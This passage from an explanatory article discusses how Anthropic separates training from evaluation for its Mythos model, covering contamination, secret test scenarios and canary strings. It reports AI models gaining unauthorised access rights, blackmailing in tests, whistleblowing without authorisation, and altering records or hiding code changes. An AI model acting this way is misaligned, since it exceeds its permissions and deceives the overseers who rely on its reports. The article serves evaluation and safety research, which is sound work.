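Anthropic followed this approach after Mythos took unauthorised actions during early internal use, such as gaining access rights it should not have had. The new training environments penalised such actions in settings deliberately unlike the evaluations, and staff did not use evaluation scores to adjust the environments.

The approach is slow. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedies for blackmail and chose not to train against some problems, including unauthorised whistleblowing, because it had not investigated their causes thoroughly enough. A developer whose model is causing serious harm now may have to train directly against the failure, even though the old test will then lose much of its value.

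The separation also cannot be complete, because the company uses results from the outer layer to decide which faults to fix, and each repair makes the next result from that layer a little less independent. New scenarios help reduce this problem. After its models had improved on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found different failures, including agents that altered records or hid changes to code.

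Keeping the measurement scenarios secret protects them from being used in training, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether they are realistic, difficult or different from the training data. Anthropic even withheld parts of the Mythos report's section on contamination from the public version to protect its intellectual property. The company's technical staff can read the missing passages, and it promised access to some external reviewers, but everyone else has to trust the summary.

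Publishing test scenarios lets developers train on them. This applies to any scenarios that come with the open version of Anthropic's auditing tool, which the company prepared so that others could run the same kind of tests on any developer's model. Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find and remove the files. Filtering is voluntary, though, and it misses copies that have lost the string.

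A reasonable compromise is to let outside evaluators write their own scenarios, test models from several developers on them, keep each set private until they stop relying on it, and then publish it. No developer would then control both the training and the test. But outside tests would probably not have revealed the error that exposed Claude's reasoning to the reward programs. To find such errors, reviewers also need access to the training code and records.
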